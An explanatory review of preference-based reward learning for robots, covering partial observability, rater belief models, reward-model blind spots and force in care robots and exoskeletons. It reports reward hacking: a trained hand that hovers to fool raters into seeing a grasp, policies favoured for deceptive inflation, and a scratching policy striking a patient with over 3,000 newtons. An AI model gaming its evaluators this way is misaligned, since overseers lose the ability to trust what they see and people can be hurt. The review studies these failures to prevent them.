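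All three systems combine a strength of learned rewards with one of written rewards. People, or models standing in for them, judge style by watching, and an engineer can still read the resulting program, change a weight, or calculate the crash rate it implies. However, raters can choose only among behaviours produced by the proposed programs. If no program contains the term needed to make a jump look human, choosing the best of six will not add it, though a comment might prompt the language model to do so.

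In *Integrating task objectives for improved performance of preference-based reinforcement learning*, Hu, Zhai and colleagues (2026) object that reward programs from language models may contain hard-to-detect logical errors, as the leg penalty did. They keep the learned network but borrow the idea of a score from Eureka. People first compare clips. The system then sorts recorded runs by a simple score, such as whether a door opened, and trains the network to prefer the successful ones. This reduces both the number of human answers needed and the harm done by mistaken ones. However, the method again depends on a score, so if the HumanoidBench reward were used as that score, the network would learn to value hopping backwards.

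### How far raters agree about style

Methods that rely on human judgement of style need that judgement to be fairly stable. The two BIRD raters scored clips from 1 to 5 for completion (whether the policy did the task) and naturalness (whether it did the task as they expected). The table gives the rank correlations between sets of ratings.

| Ratings compared | Completion | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
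| One rater against the other | 0.83 (24 clips) | 0.54 (17 clips) |
| The same rater, shown the clip again | 0.91 (19 clips) | 0.71 (16 clips) |

The two raters agreed less about naturalness than about completion, and each was also less consistent with their own earlier ratings of naturalness, so differences in taste cannot explain all of the disagreement. But the samples are tiny, and by a cruder measure, the share of clips given identical scores, the raters agreed more about naturalness (53%) than about completion (42%). Neither rater compared clips side by side. Doing so might have produced more consistent answers, as it did when Shah and colleagues had people judge areas and distances.

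If the lower agreement is typical, a reward learned from judgements of style is trained on noisier labels than one learned from judgements of success. The same noise affects the selection of reward programs, but selection needs less information from the labels, because it only has to rank a few dozen finished policies, while a reward network has to estimate the reward at each moment from the same labels.

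The noise matters less when the behaviour is clearly bad. The raters were highly confident in all their naturalness ratings for the humanoid tasks, but in only 60% for simple arm tasks and 47% for care tasks. One person can probably reject a flailing gait after a single viewing. To choose between two reasonable ways for an arm to pick up a block, an engineer should show each pair to several people and expect some disagreement.

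## The robot hand that only seemed to grasp

Human comparisons can reward the wrong behavior when the video doesn't show what raters need to judge. In a 2017 experiment, OpenAI used comparisons of video clips to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the ball so that it only seemed to be holding it. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped raters judge depth. It published an animation of the false grasp but did not report how often the grasp fooled people.

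Unlike the endless rallies in Pong, this failure would have persisted despite new comparisons during training. The network had learned what the raters told it, and raters would have approved of the hovering hand again in a new clip.

### Apparent return

Lang and colleagues worked out what training does under partial observability, when the rater sees only part of what determines how good the behaviour is. In their model, the rater knows that the view is incomplete. On seeing a clip, the rater considers everything that might have happened, gives each possibility a probability, and judges the clip by its average return over those possibilities. This is the clip's *apparent return*:

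$$R_{\text{app}}(A) = \sum_{X} B(X \mid A)\, R(X)$$

Here *R*(*X*) is the true return of a possible course of events *X*, and *B*(*X* | *A*) is the probability the rater assigns to *X* after watching clip *A*. The rater chooses between clips according to the Bradley–Terry model, but with apparent returns in place of true ones. The learning algorithm assumes that the rater saw everything, so it treats the apparent returns as the true ones. If comparisons are unlimited and the same events always produce the same picture, training favours the policy with the highest average apparent return.

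In a simplified version of the hand example, a real attempt to grasp the ball succeeds 60% of the time. A real grasp is worth 10 and a visible failure is worth 0. Hovering in front of the ball is also worth 0, but it always produces the same picture as a real grasp. If raters think that picture shows a real grasp with probability *b*, its apparent value is 10*b*.

| Policy | True average | Apparent average | Apparent, *b* = 0.9 | Apparent, *b* = 0.1 |
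|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 6 | 6*b* | 5.4 | 0.6 |
| Hovering | 0 | 10*b* | 9 | 1 |

Hovering has a higher apparent average than really trying to grasp for every *b* above zero, because hovering produces the picture of success every time and a real attempt produces it only 60% of the time. Telling the raters to be more suspicious lowers *b*, which reduces both apparent averages in the same proportion. If *b* reaches zero, both averages are zero and training favors neither policy.

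Suspicion would not help, even if raters thought hovering was worse than a visible failure. An honest attempt produces the image of a successful grasp some of the time, so its average score always falls between the score for hovering, which produces that image every time, and the score for failing visibly, which never does. If raters were suspicious enough to score the image below a visible failure, the highest-scoring policy would be to fail visibly every time.

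This calculation uses the same *b* for every clip. A perfectly rational rater who knew which policy made each clip could set *b* to 1 for the hand that really grasps and 0 for the one that hovers. Lang and colleagues show that the apparent and true averages would then be equal. But such a rater could judge the policy without watching any clips, so this case has little practical use.

The white lines worked because they made grasping and hovering look different. A viewer can then tell a real grasp, worth 10, from hovering, worth 0, so the apparent averages match the true ones, 6 and 0.

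Such a fix has to work everywhere the hand operates. Suppose a second camera covers only the left half of the table. A real attempt to grasp the ball then looks better on the left, by 6 to 0, but hovering still looks better on the right, by 10*b* to 6*b*. If the policy can sense where the ball is, the best-looking policy grasps the ball on the left and hovers on the right.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

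To describe what goes wrong more generally, Lang and colleagues measure how far raters misjudge each run. The *overestimation error* is the amount by which the apparent return exceeds the true one, or zero if it doesn't. The *underestimation error* is the amount by which the true return exceeds the apparent one, or zero. They then define two faults, both relative to the policy that is truly best:

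- *Deceptive inflation* means that a policy has a larger average overestimation error and a higher apparent return.
- *Overjustification* means that a policy has a smaller average underestimation error and a lower true return.

The word "deceptive" does not imply an intention. It means that training has favoured a policy because raters believe something false about it.

Their theorem applies when a best-looking policy is not truly best and the truly best policy is not best-looking either. The best-looking policy must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. Replacing the truly best policy with the best-looking one raises the apparent return and lowers the true return, so the gap between them grows. That gap equals the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error, so it can grow only if overestimation rises or underestimation falls.

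Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, restate the result as an inequality in which the gap must grow by at least as much as the true return falls. For the hand with *b* at 0.9, the gap grows by 9.6, from −0.6 to 9, while the true return falls by 6.

| | Honest attempt | Hovering |
|---|---|---|
| True return | 6 | 0 |
| Apparent return | 5.4 | 9 |
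| Average overestimation error | 0 | 9 |
| Average underestimation error | 0.6 | 0 |

Hovering is clearly deceptive inflation, but strictly it also meets the definition of overjustification. Raters undervalue each real grasp by 1 because they suspect it might be fake, and a hand that only hovers avoids this error because it never grasps.

Lang and colleagues use that second term differently, for a policy that gives up real value to make its good work visible. They compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole meeting explaining last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps. The hand could do this too. Suppose it can hold the ball up with its fingers plainly visible around it, but drops the ball more often and succeeds only 50% of the time. Raters have no doubts about this grasp, so its true and apparent averages are both 5. With *b* at 0.4, hovering looks worth 4 and an ordinary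 attempt looks worth 2.4, so training favours holding the ball up.

In this case suspicion helps because it raises the true return from 0 to 5, although the ordinary grasp would return 1 point more. But suspicion helps only when it is strong enough and some behaviour gives the rater clear evidence. If *b* is above 0.5, the rater again prefers hovering.

A policy can be good even if raters overestimate it. Lang and colleagues construct cases where raters overestimate the best policy, and others where they underestimate a policy that is still not the best. An engineer who finds that raters are too generous therefore still has to check whether another policy would do better.

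The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same picture, and it describes the policy that training would reach with unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation. Real training might never produce hovering, in which case the bad view would do no harm. The analysis also assumes that raters calculate average returns and make errors at the rates given by the Bradley–Terry model. Lang and colleagues consider this optimistic and expect practical problems to be at least as bad.

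### Modelling what the rater believes

The learning algorithm goes wrong by assuming that the rater saw everything, so an obvious remedy is to tell it what the rater believes. Suppose the engineer knows that *b* is 0.9. Let *g* be the value of a real grasp and *h* the value of hovering, with a visible failure fixed at 0. From the raters' choices, the algorithm learns that the successful picture is worth 9, which gives one equation:

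$$0.9\,g + 0.1\,h = 9$$

The true values, 10 for a real grasp and 0 for hovering, satisfy it. Adding 1 to the first and subtracting 9 from the second gives 11 and −9, which also satisfy it and would change none of the raters' choices. The opposite change gives 9 and 9. Under those values, hovering earns 9 and the honest attempt earns 5.4, so the hand hovers even though the algorithm has a perfect model of the rater.

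Lang and colleagues prove a general version of this. Even with unlimited comparisons and exactly known beliefs, choices determine the return only up to an added constant and what they call the *ambiguity*. The ambiguity is the set of changes to the return that some reward function could produce and that average to zero under the rater's belief, whatever picture the rater sees. Sometimes no such change exists, and the choices then determine the best policy, as they would if the rater had a full view. In other cases the ambiguity does serious damage. In one of their examples, a return that fits all the choices leads to a worse policy than ignoring the rater's beliefs would.

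They also tested the remedy on toy software-installation tasks with a simulated rater whose beliefs they knew. The remedy found the best policy in three of four settings, once by luck, while standard learning never did.

A follow-up paper, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025), models raters more realistically. It assumes that people think in features, such as whether the hand is holding the ball, rather than assigning probabilities to every possible sequence of finger positions. If a rater praises a hovering hand because they believe it is grasping the ball, the praise is good evidence about the value of grasping, and the algorithm should credit it to grasping instead of hovering.

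Lang and Forré show when this is enough to recover the true return. They represent each run as a list of feature strengths, and what the rater believes about each clip as another such list. The ambiguity disappears if every run's list is a weighted sum of the raters' belief lists. Raters must therefore sometimes notice each bad feature that could occur, though they need not notice it every time.

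For the hand, a few clips filmed from the side would be enough. If raters recognise hovering in these clips and judge it no better than a visible failure, *h* is 0 and the equation gives *g* = 10. The raters can go on misreading the front view, because the algorithm can now correct for their mistakes. The engineer's estimate of *b* does not have to be exact. If it is 0.8 instead of 0.9, *g* is 11.25, and the honest attempt still scores much higher. Lang and colleagues prove more generally that when there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the return.

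Prior knowledge can also resolve the ambiguity, as the side view does. An engineer who is sure that hovering is worth no more than failing can build that constraint into the fit without collecting extra clips. But the engineer has to think of hovering in advance, and people often turn to comparisons because they cannot list everything that matters.

Lang and Forré also suggest using a large pretrained model so that the engineer doesn't have to write down the rater's beliefs by hand. The model turns both pictures and complete records of a run into internal features. While fitting the reward, the engineer would show the model only what the raters saw. Afterward, the model would read the complete record and score what really happened. This should work if the model represents a grasp the same way in pictures and records, and if the raters' clips were varied enough. The paper is purely theoretical,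 and Lang and Forré call the proposal preliminary.

Li and colleagues object that existing belief models need someone to specify the possible beliefs by hand, an approach that does not extend to the open-ended tasks of language-model agents. The objection is weaker for a robot hand and a ball, because they involve few features. It would be stronger for a robot that tidies a whole house.

More comparisons also can't make up for a wrong model of what is hidden. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study the related case in which the learning algorithm, not the rater, has to infer the hidden state. Part of their bound on the error in the learned reward shrinks as comparisons accumulate, but the part caused by mistakes in inferring the hidden state remains however many comparisons people make. A physical hand that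 must estimate the ball's position from its own sensors would have this problem in addition to the one caused by the raters' poor view.

### Giving some raters a full view

An engineer can pay for some clips to be labelled by raters who see everything, instead of modelling raters' beliefs. Lang and colleagues suggest mixing these expensive labels with cheap ones from raters who see only part of what happens. The algorithm has to know which labels are which, because otherwise the more numerous cheap labels outweigh the expensive ones.

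Suppose raters make 100 comparisons between hovering and a visible failure, ten of them with a full view. They call those ten ties and prefer hovering in the other 90. Counting a tie as half a win for each side, hovering wins 95% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 2.9 under the Bradley–Terry model. In another 100 comparisons, between a real grasp and hovering, raters prefer the real grasp in the ten with a full view and call the other 90 ties. The real grasp wins 55% of the time, a gap of 0.2. With a visible failure set at 0, a network fitted to these comparisons would assign rewards of about 2.9 to hovering and 3.1 to a real grasp. An attempt at a real grasp that succeeds 60% of the time would average 1.9, so the hand would still hover.

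If the algorithm treats full-view labels as more reliable evidence, a few of them can settle what the partial labels leave open. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) formulates the budget problem for judgements of AI-generated outputs, in which a preference alone costs 1 and a preference together with the true outcome costs more. If the fuller label costs 10, a budget of 1,000 buys either 1,000 ordinary comparisons or 500 ordinary comparisons and 50 full labels. The second option is better for the hand, because no number of ordinary comparisons can distinguish a real grasp from a fake one.

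Evidence from language models also suggests that collecting more data does little to make up for poor data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that adding 12 million uncurated preference pairs to a smaller starting set hardly improved a reward model, while adding curated pairs improved it steadily. The parallel with the robot hand is loose, though, because curating text differs from adding a camera.

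*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) proposes that when people compare clips, their attention be directed to features that their earlier teaching left unclear. It builds on work in which robots detect these features from patterns in what people have taught them. This can help when raters have overlooked something, but attention alone cannot reveal a gap between fingers and ball that the camera does not show.

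### When the picture shows the failure and the rater misses it

A rater can misread even a complete view. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found this in *CriticHack* with Robometer, a general-purpose reward model that scores video frames of a robot against a written instruction. They told a robot arm to open the middle drawer. The frames showed which drawer opened, yet Robometer gave failed attempts that opened the upper drawer an average score of 0.61, close to the 0.64 it gave successful ones. The initial policy's attempts averaged only 0.32 overall, because most achieved little.

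Luo and colleagues then trained policies in simulation on different rewards and ran them on a physical arm, with 120 trials for each row of the table.

| Reward used in training | Opened the right drawer | Failed and opened the wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (the initial policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| The simulator's record of task completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer on altered frames | 18.3% | 10.8% |

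Training on Robometer improved the success rate but also nearly tripled the rate of opening the wrong drawer, which an engineer tracking only success would have missed. The completion signal, a written reward based on the drawer's measured position, raised success without this side effect. The gap between the two wrong-drawer rates is 14 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 10 points, but the same pattern appeared in simulated experiments and with a second reward model.

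Robometer had looked accurate beforehand because it scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, this fell to 54%, little better than chance. The weakness didn't show in the overall figure because at least three quarters of the failures were easy to recognize, as the arm made no progress in them.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a rule. When training keeps a policy fairly close to where it started, an outcome becomes more common if it scores higher on average than the attempts it can replace. Early on, most attempts are obvious failures, so anything that resembles success becomes more common.

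The same would happen to the hand. Suppose an untrained hand grasps the ball in 5% of attempts, hovers so that it only appears to grasp it in 5%, and visibly fails in 90%. If training multiplies the ratio of apparent successes to visible failures by nine, real grasps and hovering both rise to 25%, and visible failures fall to 50%. The true success rate is five times higher, but half of the apparent successes are still fake.

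The rule also gives a test to run before training. The engineer records the initial policy's attempts, labels the outcome of each and compares the average score for each outcome. In nine training studies, the test correctly predicted whether the learned reward would produce more wrong-object failures than the true one, and seven of the predictions came before training. In one study, a robot had to stack a red cube with a similar decoy nearby. Stacks of the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69% in the layout the test flagged and fell to zero in two layouts it did not flag. The test needed between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 in a single training run. For the robot hand, though, somebody with a better view than the raters would have to label the attempts.

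When the test flags a reward, training more gently only slows the damage. Luo and colleagues instead used the simulator to return every object not named in the instruction to its starting place after each attempt, then re-rendered the frames for Robometer. Opening the wrong drawer now looked the same as doing nothing, and the problem disappeared. This fix needs a simulator but no labels.

### A better view or a written term

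A written reward could also solve this problem for a simulated hand. The simulator tracks the ball and the fingers, so a term for lifting the ball would not depend on the camera. The hand might still exploit that term, for example by flicking the ball into the air, but raters could spot this from almost any angle. The engineer could therefore use the written term to check that the ball has left the table and comparisons to judge how well the hand holds it.

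On a physical robot, the engineer has to add a way to tell a real grasp from an apparent one, perhaps a second camera or touch sensors in the fingertips. But video can't directly show how hard a hand is squeezing, or any harm that appears after the clip ends.

An engineer can test whether a camera view is good enough before collecting any comparisons. Hovering is easy to script, so the engineer can mix a few scripted fakes with real grasps and ask the raters which are which. The scripted fakes will not cover every trick the policy might learn, so it is worth repeating the test during training with clips from the current policy, using an angle the raters do not normally see to check which grasps are real.

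## Care robots and exoskeletons, where cameras do not show the force

When Christiano and colleagues tested learned rewards on simulated robots, they left out the usual penalty for large joint torques because raters cannot see torque. If they had kept it, the policies trained on human comparisons would probably have scored worse, since the raters could not have taught a robot to use less torque.

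When a robot washes a patient or moves someone's legs, doing the job well depends largely on how hard it pushes, whereas wasted torque in a simulated Hopper harms nobody. A sensor can measure that force and the patient can feel it, but a rater watching a video has to guess it.

### What raters teach about a force they cannot see

Suppose a robot washes a patient's forearm with a sponge. Raters see only video. The reward network's inputs include the force on the sponge but nothing about dirt.

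If the sponge presses with 3 newtons in one clip and 30 in another, and the clips look identical, raters can only guess or call a tie. Over many answers their guesses split evenly, so the best fit gives both clips the same reward and the network learns to ignore force. With few answers, chance may lead the network to reward the harder press, which is worse than ignoring force. If raters guess on 20 such pairs, they will split 12 to 8 or more unevenly about half the time. A 12–8 split in favour of the harder press makes its reward 0.4 points higher. A "tie" button removes this noise but adds no information about force.

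Often, though, pressing harder changes what the camera shows. Suppose that 3 newtons leave a streak of dirt, 6 leave a faint streak and 9 leave the arm clean, and that raters prefer each result to the one before it 73% of the time. Each step is then worth 1 point of reward. Force is the only input the network can use to explain these choices, so it learns to add 1 point for every 3 newtons. It may continue to do so at forces no rater has judged.

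| Force | What the rater sees | First learned reward | Learned reward after new comparisons | Value to the patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 N | a streak | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 N | a faint streak | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 N | a clean arm | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 60 N | a clean arm | 19 | 2 | −48 |

The last column assumes that the patient would subtract one point for every newton above 10. Under the first learned reward, the policy learns to press as hard as it can. New comparisons during training would have stopped the endless rallies in Pong, but here they correct only part of the mistake. Once the robot presses with 60 newtons, raters see a clean arm in both the 60-newton and the 9-newton clips, so they split evenly and the reward for 60 newtons drops to 2. It drops no further because 60 newtons looks no worse than 9 on camera. The same partial observability made the robot hand appear to grasp an object when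 it hadn't, but here the camera doesn't show the patient's pain.

A real patient might wince, and a rater could learn from that. But a patient who is asleep, sedated or paralysed may show nothing.

The same thing could have happened in the 2017 experiments. The reward network's inputs included the robot's actions, which are torques on these robots. Running faster usually takes more torque, so raters who preferred the faster robot may have taught the network to reward torque, whereas the missing penalty would have discouraged it.

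### Three thousand newtons on a patient's arm

Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues (2025), in *Assistax*, describe five simulated tasks in which a seven-jointed arm cares for a person: scratching an itch, brushing teeth, feeding, washing an arm in bed and lifting a weak arm. Each has a written reward. For scratching, the reward aims for a contact force of 3 newtons and a tool speed of 0.1 metres per second. Its force part is

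$$\frac{f}{3}\, e^{-f/3}$$

where *f* is the force in newtons. This is highest at 3 newtons. At 6 newtons it has fallen to 74% of its peak, and at 30 newtons to about 0.1%.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a scratching policy trained on a reward that a language model had written. The policy earned at least 75% of Assistax's own reward, yet at one point it pushed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, a thousand times the target and roughly the weight of a 300-kilogram load. The researchers say this is enough to cause severe pain, and they cite ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work alongside people. It has separate limits for quasi-static contact, in which the robot presses steadily on a part of the body, and transient contact, which is a brief knock.

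The simulator computes the contact force at every step, and the written reward has a term for it, but that term never falls below zero. A step at 3,000 newtons earns no scratching reward, the same as a step without contact. A run lasts 1,000 steps, so a single violent step loses the policy at most one step's worth of scratching reward. The driving rewards that penalized crashes too little had a similar fault. To make the policy avoid such a blow, a designer would have to subtract a large amount for any force above the limit, or make the limit a constraint that no amount of other reward can offset.

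The figure may be too high because Assistax models bodies as rigid blocks and capsules to run fast. A knock that soft tissue would spread out can appear as a sharp spike in force between rigid shapes. Even a tenth of that figure would be 100 times the target.

Assistax also has a second written reward for *how* the robot does the job. It is worth between 40% and 50% of the maximum reward per step. By default, the simulated person wants a force between 1.5 and 3.5 newtons and a speed between 0.06 and 0.14 metres per second, and loses a little each time the robot breaks contact and touches again, which discourages poking. Any force inside the range earns full marks. Outside it, the mark is

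$$e^{-(f-2.5)^2/2}$$

so it drops to 0.61 just above 3.5 newtons, 0.14 at 4.5 and 0.01 at 5.5. The policy that struck the patient scored poorly on this reward, which would have warned an engineer who looked at it. As a training signal, however, it has the same weakness as the first. A firm scratch at 10 newtons and a blow at 3,000 both earn practically nothing, and so does not touching the patient at all.

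Hinckeldey and colleagues drew these ranges at random, with upper limits of up to 5 newtons, to create a varied population of simulated people, so the ranges are not evidence of what patients like. In a deliberately hard test, they trained a robot with five of these simulated people and tried it on 625 others. It did markedly worse with the new people, almost entirely because it adapted badly to their preferences, even though its inputs included their preferred ranges. Writing down a comfortable force for one patient therefore does not establish what will be comfortable for the next.

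### People and a vision model watch the same videos

The table sets the completion ratings from BIRD's two raters, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, beside the scores that the simulator calculated.

| Tasks | Clips | Average score | Average human rating | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (simple arm tasks) | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Gym MuJoCo (Hopper and similar robots) | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
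| Assistax (care) | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench (walking and crawling) | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

On the care tasks, the raters thought the robots had done nearly twice as well as the score indicated. The score counts only the time when the tool is in the right place and the contact force meets a set condition. This is harder to see than whether a button has gone down. The robot's arm would reach the patient and hold a plausible pose, and the raters often could not tell from the camera's distance whether the tool was touching its target. The patient's simulated arms are rigid, so they do not dent when the robot presses on them.

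HumanoidBench has the lowest correlation, but for a different reason. The raters could see the flailing and marked it down, while the written score rewarded it. When ratings and scores differ, an engineer therefore needs to work out which is wrong before changing either. The Assistax correlation is imprecise because it comes from only five tasks. Its 95% interval runs from 0.00 to 0.76, so the true correlation could be close to the one for simple arm tasks.

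Raters' stated confidence does not reliably indicate when they are missing something they cannot see. High-confidence ratings differed from the score by 0.19 on average, medium-confidence ratings by 0.32 and low-confidence ratings by 0.27. The differences between confidence levels are too uncertain to rank them, but they do not support rechecking only the answers that raters mark as doubtful.

A vision-language model that replaces the human judges has the same problem. BIRD's judge, Claude Opus 5, received 20 evenly spaced frames from each run, about 50 steps apart, so a brief blow can fall between frames. A frame that does catch the blow shows a tool resting on an arm and looks much the same as it would at 3 newtons. A more capable model might read the pose more accurately, but it would still have to infer the force from a picture that hardly changes with it.

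The judge was also less accurate than the human raters on policies with high scores, with an average error of about 0.42 compared with about 0.23. These averages cover all the kinds of task, so they do not isolate the effect of invisible force. The judge also scored clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome. The researchers discovered this only when they watched the clips, and they then filmed them again from a better angle.

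One advantage of a model is that an engineer can easily add numbers to its input. The BIRD researchers recommend giving a model the measurements that success depends on, such as velocity if the task is about speed. Their improved version of RDA, a video-judging method, showed the judge measurements of the robot's state alongside the frames. They made this change together with four others and did not test it separately, so nobody knows how much it helped.

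### The person being washed as the rater

Patients know things about contact that video doesn't show. Madan, Lin and colleagues (2025) built a bed-bathing system around that knowledge in *PrioriTouch*. Their robot uses its whole arm, so it may have to lean on a patient's shoulder and stomach to wipe the upper arm. Easing the pressure in one place can increase it in another, so the robot needs an order of priority among body parts as well as a comfortable limit for each.

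They began with a survey of 98 adults with an average age of 58, about half of whom reported a disability. Each looked at a drawing of a soft, inflated home robot and marked where its touch would be acceptable on a body divided into 37 regions. Hands and arms were the most popular, and hardly anyone chose the buttocks or genitals. Madan and colleagues then turned the answers into a force limit for each part of the body:

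$$\text{limit} = 0.7 \times \text{pain limit} \times \text{share}$$

The pain limits come from published biomechanical research. The share is how often people chose that body part, divided by how often they chose the most popular one. If a part has a pain limit of 100 newtons and people chose it half as often as the most popular one, the formula gives a limit of 35 newtons. This is a cautious starting point, but it turns opinions about where a robot may touch into limits on how hard it may press, which the survey did not ask about. The respondents were also imagining the touch, and Madan and colleagues warn that such answers can differ from what people find comfortable once a robot is pressing on them.

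The robot therefore keeps learning during the wash:

1. The patient says what is wrong, for example that their stomach hurts a bit. The system turns this into a part of the body and one of four changes: much less force, slightly less, slightly more or much more.
2. The robot moves away from the patient and lowers or raises the limit for that part.
3. In a simulated copy of the scene, the system tries different priorities until it finds an order that respects the new limits.
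4. The robot resumes washing with the new order.

The third step took 52 seconds on average at first, and about 30 once the estimates had improved. It spares the patient the experiments. A patient who rates by touch has to undergo every option, including the painful ones, whereas someone rating video can watch bad clips without being hurt.

Eight people without visible mobility limitations tried the system on a real robot arm that wiped ground coffee off their limbs. Seven preferred it to a simpler version that always prioritized the contact furthest over its limit. On scales from 1 to 5, they rated its comfort at 4.82, against 4.65 for the simpler version, and its safety at 4.65, against 4.59. Both differences are small compared with the spread of the answers. The gap in how well it washed was larger, 3.06 against 2.53, so the participants may have preferred it mainly because it got them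 cleaner.

In a separate test, 11 people aged 21 to 28 sat or lay with a robot arm resting on them and gave feedback either in words or as a change in newtons. Ten preferred words, and all three measures of workload (mental demand, hurry and irritation) were significantly lower with words. People evidently find it hard to put a number on a force even when they can feel it. To say "a bit less", they only have to compare the present contact with the one they want, which is easier, much as they found it easier to compare distances than to estimate them in miles.

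### Exoskeleton wearers compare gaits

An exoskeleton is a motorised frame that straps to the body and moves or assists the wearer's joints, so the wearer feels every step. In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019) worked with Atalante, an exoskeleton with 12 motorised joints that walks for people who cannot. An optimiser computes its gaits in advance by minimising a hand-written cost function, typically the energy used per distance travelled, subject to physical constraints that keep the walk stable. Nobody knew how to write comfort into that function, so Tucker and colleagues let the wearer choose among the finished gaits.

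Their algorithm, CoSpar, keeps an estimate of how much the wearer likes each gait and how uncertain that estimate is. It draws one plausible set of values from the estimate, tries the gait that looks best under them and asks whether the wearer liked it more or less than recent ones. The wearer can also say "no preference", or suggest a change such as a longer step, which counts as a vote for the suggested gait over the current one. The model of choice is a close relative of Bradley–Terry:

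$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{f(A)-f(B)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

Here *f* is how much the wearer likes a gait, σ is the noise in each judgement, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference in *f* between two gaits into a probability. If that difference is √2 times σ, the wearer should pick the better gait 84% of the time.

Three people each tried 20 gaits that differed in step length. The algorithm chose similar but distinct lengths for them, and each person then ranked three of the gaits without knowing which was which. The test was small and covered only one setting. CoSpar needed far fewer answers than Hopper's backflip because it only had to find each person's preferred step length, and the optimiser had already handled balance.

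The search becomes harder as the number of settings grows. *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (2020) notes that earlier methods for exoskeletons learned over at most two settings or relied on expert knowledge to narrow the choice first, and it introduces an algorithm that handles more. *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (2026) fits a small model to each wearer during use instead of training a general model on comparisons pooled from many people, which take a lot of work to collect.

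The time a person can spend wearing an exoskeleton limits the number of comparisons they can make. In *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences* (2025), each person walked on a treadmill for ten minutes to get used to a hip exoskeleton, then made 12 comparisons, and later did another round to check the result. The number and timing were based on a pilot study and chosen so that people would not tire, or forget the first option while trying the second. Walkers have to remember the first option because they can't try both at once, the way a viewer can watch two clips side by side.

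People can compare more sensations when each one is short. In *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (Zhang, Dao and colleagues, 2026), 13 people compared three-second vibrations from a game controller, which they could repeat as often as they liked. Each person made 40 comparisons and rated their confidence in each from 1 to 5, so that the model could give more weight to the more confident answers. Forty answers were enough to predict a person's preferences well across four settings, and participants reported a low workload. However, the controller's vibrations could not hurt anyone, so the system could try any vibration it could produce.

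### Preferred settings and energy use

Researchers usually judge an exoskeleton by how much energy its wearer uses, calculated from the wearer's breathing. That measure could serve as a hand-written reward, but it responds slowly and is noisy, so tuning a device with it takes a long time. If wearers preferred the settings that saved them the most energy, their choices would be a convenient substitute.

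At first sight, a recent experiment suggests that they do. In *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking*, Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave 11 healthy people a hip exoskeleton and a remote control with a thumbstick. The participants adjusted four timings of its push and pull until they were satisfied. They weren't shown pairs of settings, but they nearly always changed one timing at a time, so they could compare each setting with the one before. They took 10.9 minutes on average and typically tried about 30 settings. With their chosen settings, they used 16.6% less energy than with the motors idle, which Schäfer and colleagues estimate is 13.1% less than walking without the device.

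Schäfer and colleagues then moved each timing 4% and 8% of a stride away from the wearer's choice, and energy use did not change significantly. The preferred settings lie on a plateau. The researchers suggest that the wearers were also weighing comfort, or favoured settings that keep working when the timing drifts. It is hard to credit the saving to the wearers' judgement, because many nearby settings would have saved about as much and the energy tests did not include everyone's starting setting.

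Preferences alone do not seem to reproduce this result reliably. In *Influence of Power Delivery Timing on the Energetics and Biomechanics of Humans*, ten people walked with a hip exoskeleton under nine conditions, and their preferences showed no relation to energy use. Nine of the ten preferred help swinging the leg forward, although help driving it backwards tended to save more energy. However, they tended to prefer having the motors on, which usually saved energy. They may have noticed the large difference between having the motors on and off but not the smaller ones, or they may have wanted something other than saving energy.

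*A Biomechanical Comparison of Proportional Electromyography Control to Biological Torque Control* compared an exoskeleton controller that followed the wearer's muscle signals with one that repeated nearly the same push at every step. Most wearers thought the first was better timed and more helpful, but it was less predictable, which bothered some of them. People did not always prefer the controller with which they used less energy.

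People can judge an exoskeleton's comfort consistently even if they judge their energy use poorly. Schäfer and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people tuned the strength and timing of an ankle exoskeleton without knowing what the controls did, and reliably returned to the same preferred setting. Engineers should therefore measure energy use directly but ask wearers about comfort. The two goals can also be compatible. In *Characterizing the relationship between peak assistance torque and metabolic cost reduction*, runners with ankle exoskeletons used less energy as the torque increased, up to their preferred limit of 0.8 newton-metres per kilogram of body weight. The savings were already levelling off by then, so keeping the torque comfortable probably sacrificed little of the possible energy savings.

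### When to trust a rater about force

The engineer has to ask whether the person or model answering the comparisons has evidence about the force. Someone watching a bed bath on video has almost none. The patient can judge pressure and pain well, but only for forces that are safe to try. No ethical study can ask a patient to compare 3 newtons with 3,000, so the upper limit has to come from a rule written before the first comparison.

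Even a rater in contact with the machine can miss some touches. *High-resolution tactile observation makes hidden racket-control mechanisms learnable* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that people are only partly aware of touches that are quick or spread over the skin. Many people who need an exoskeleton also have reduced feeling in their legs and may not notice a strap that rubs. The wearers in Schäfer's study and the people whom PrioriTouch washed had no such impairments, so their success as raters may not carry over to the patients these machines are for.

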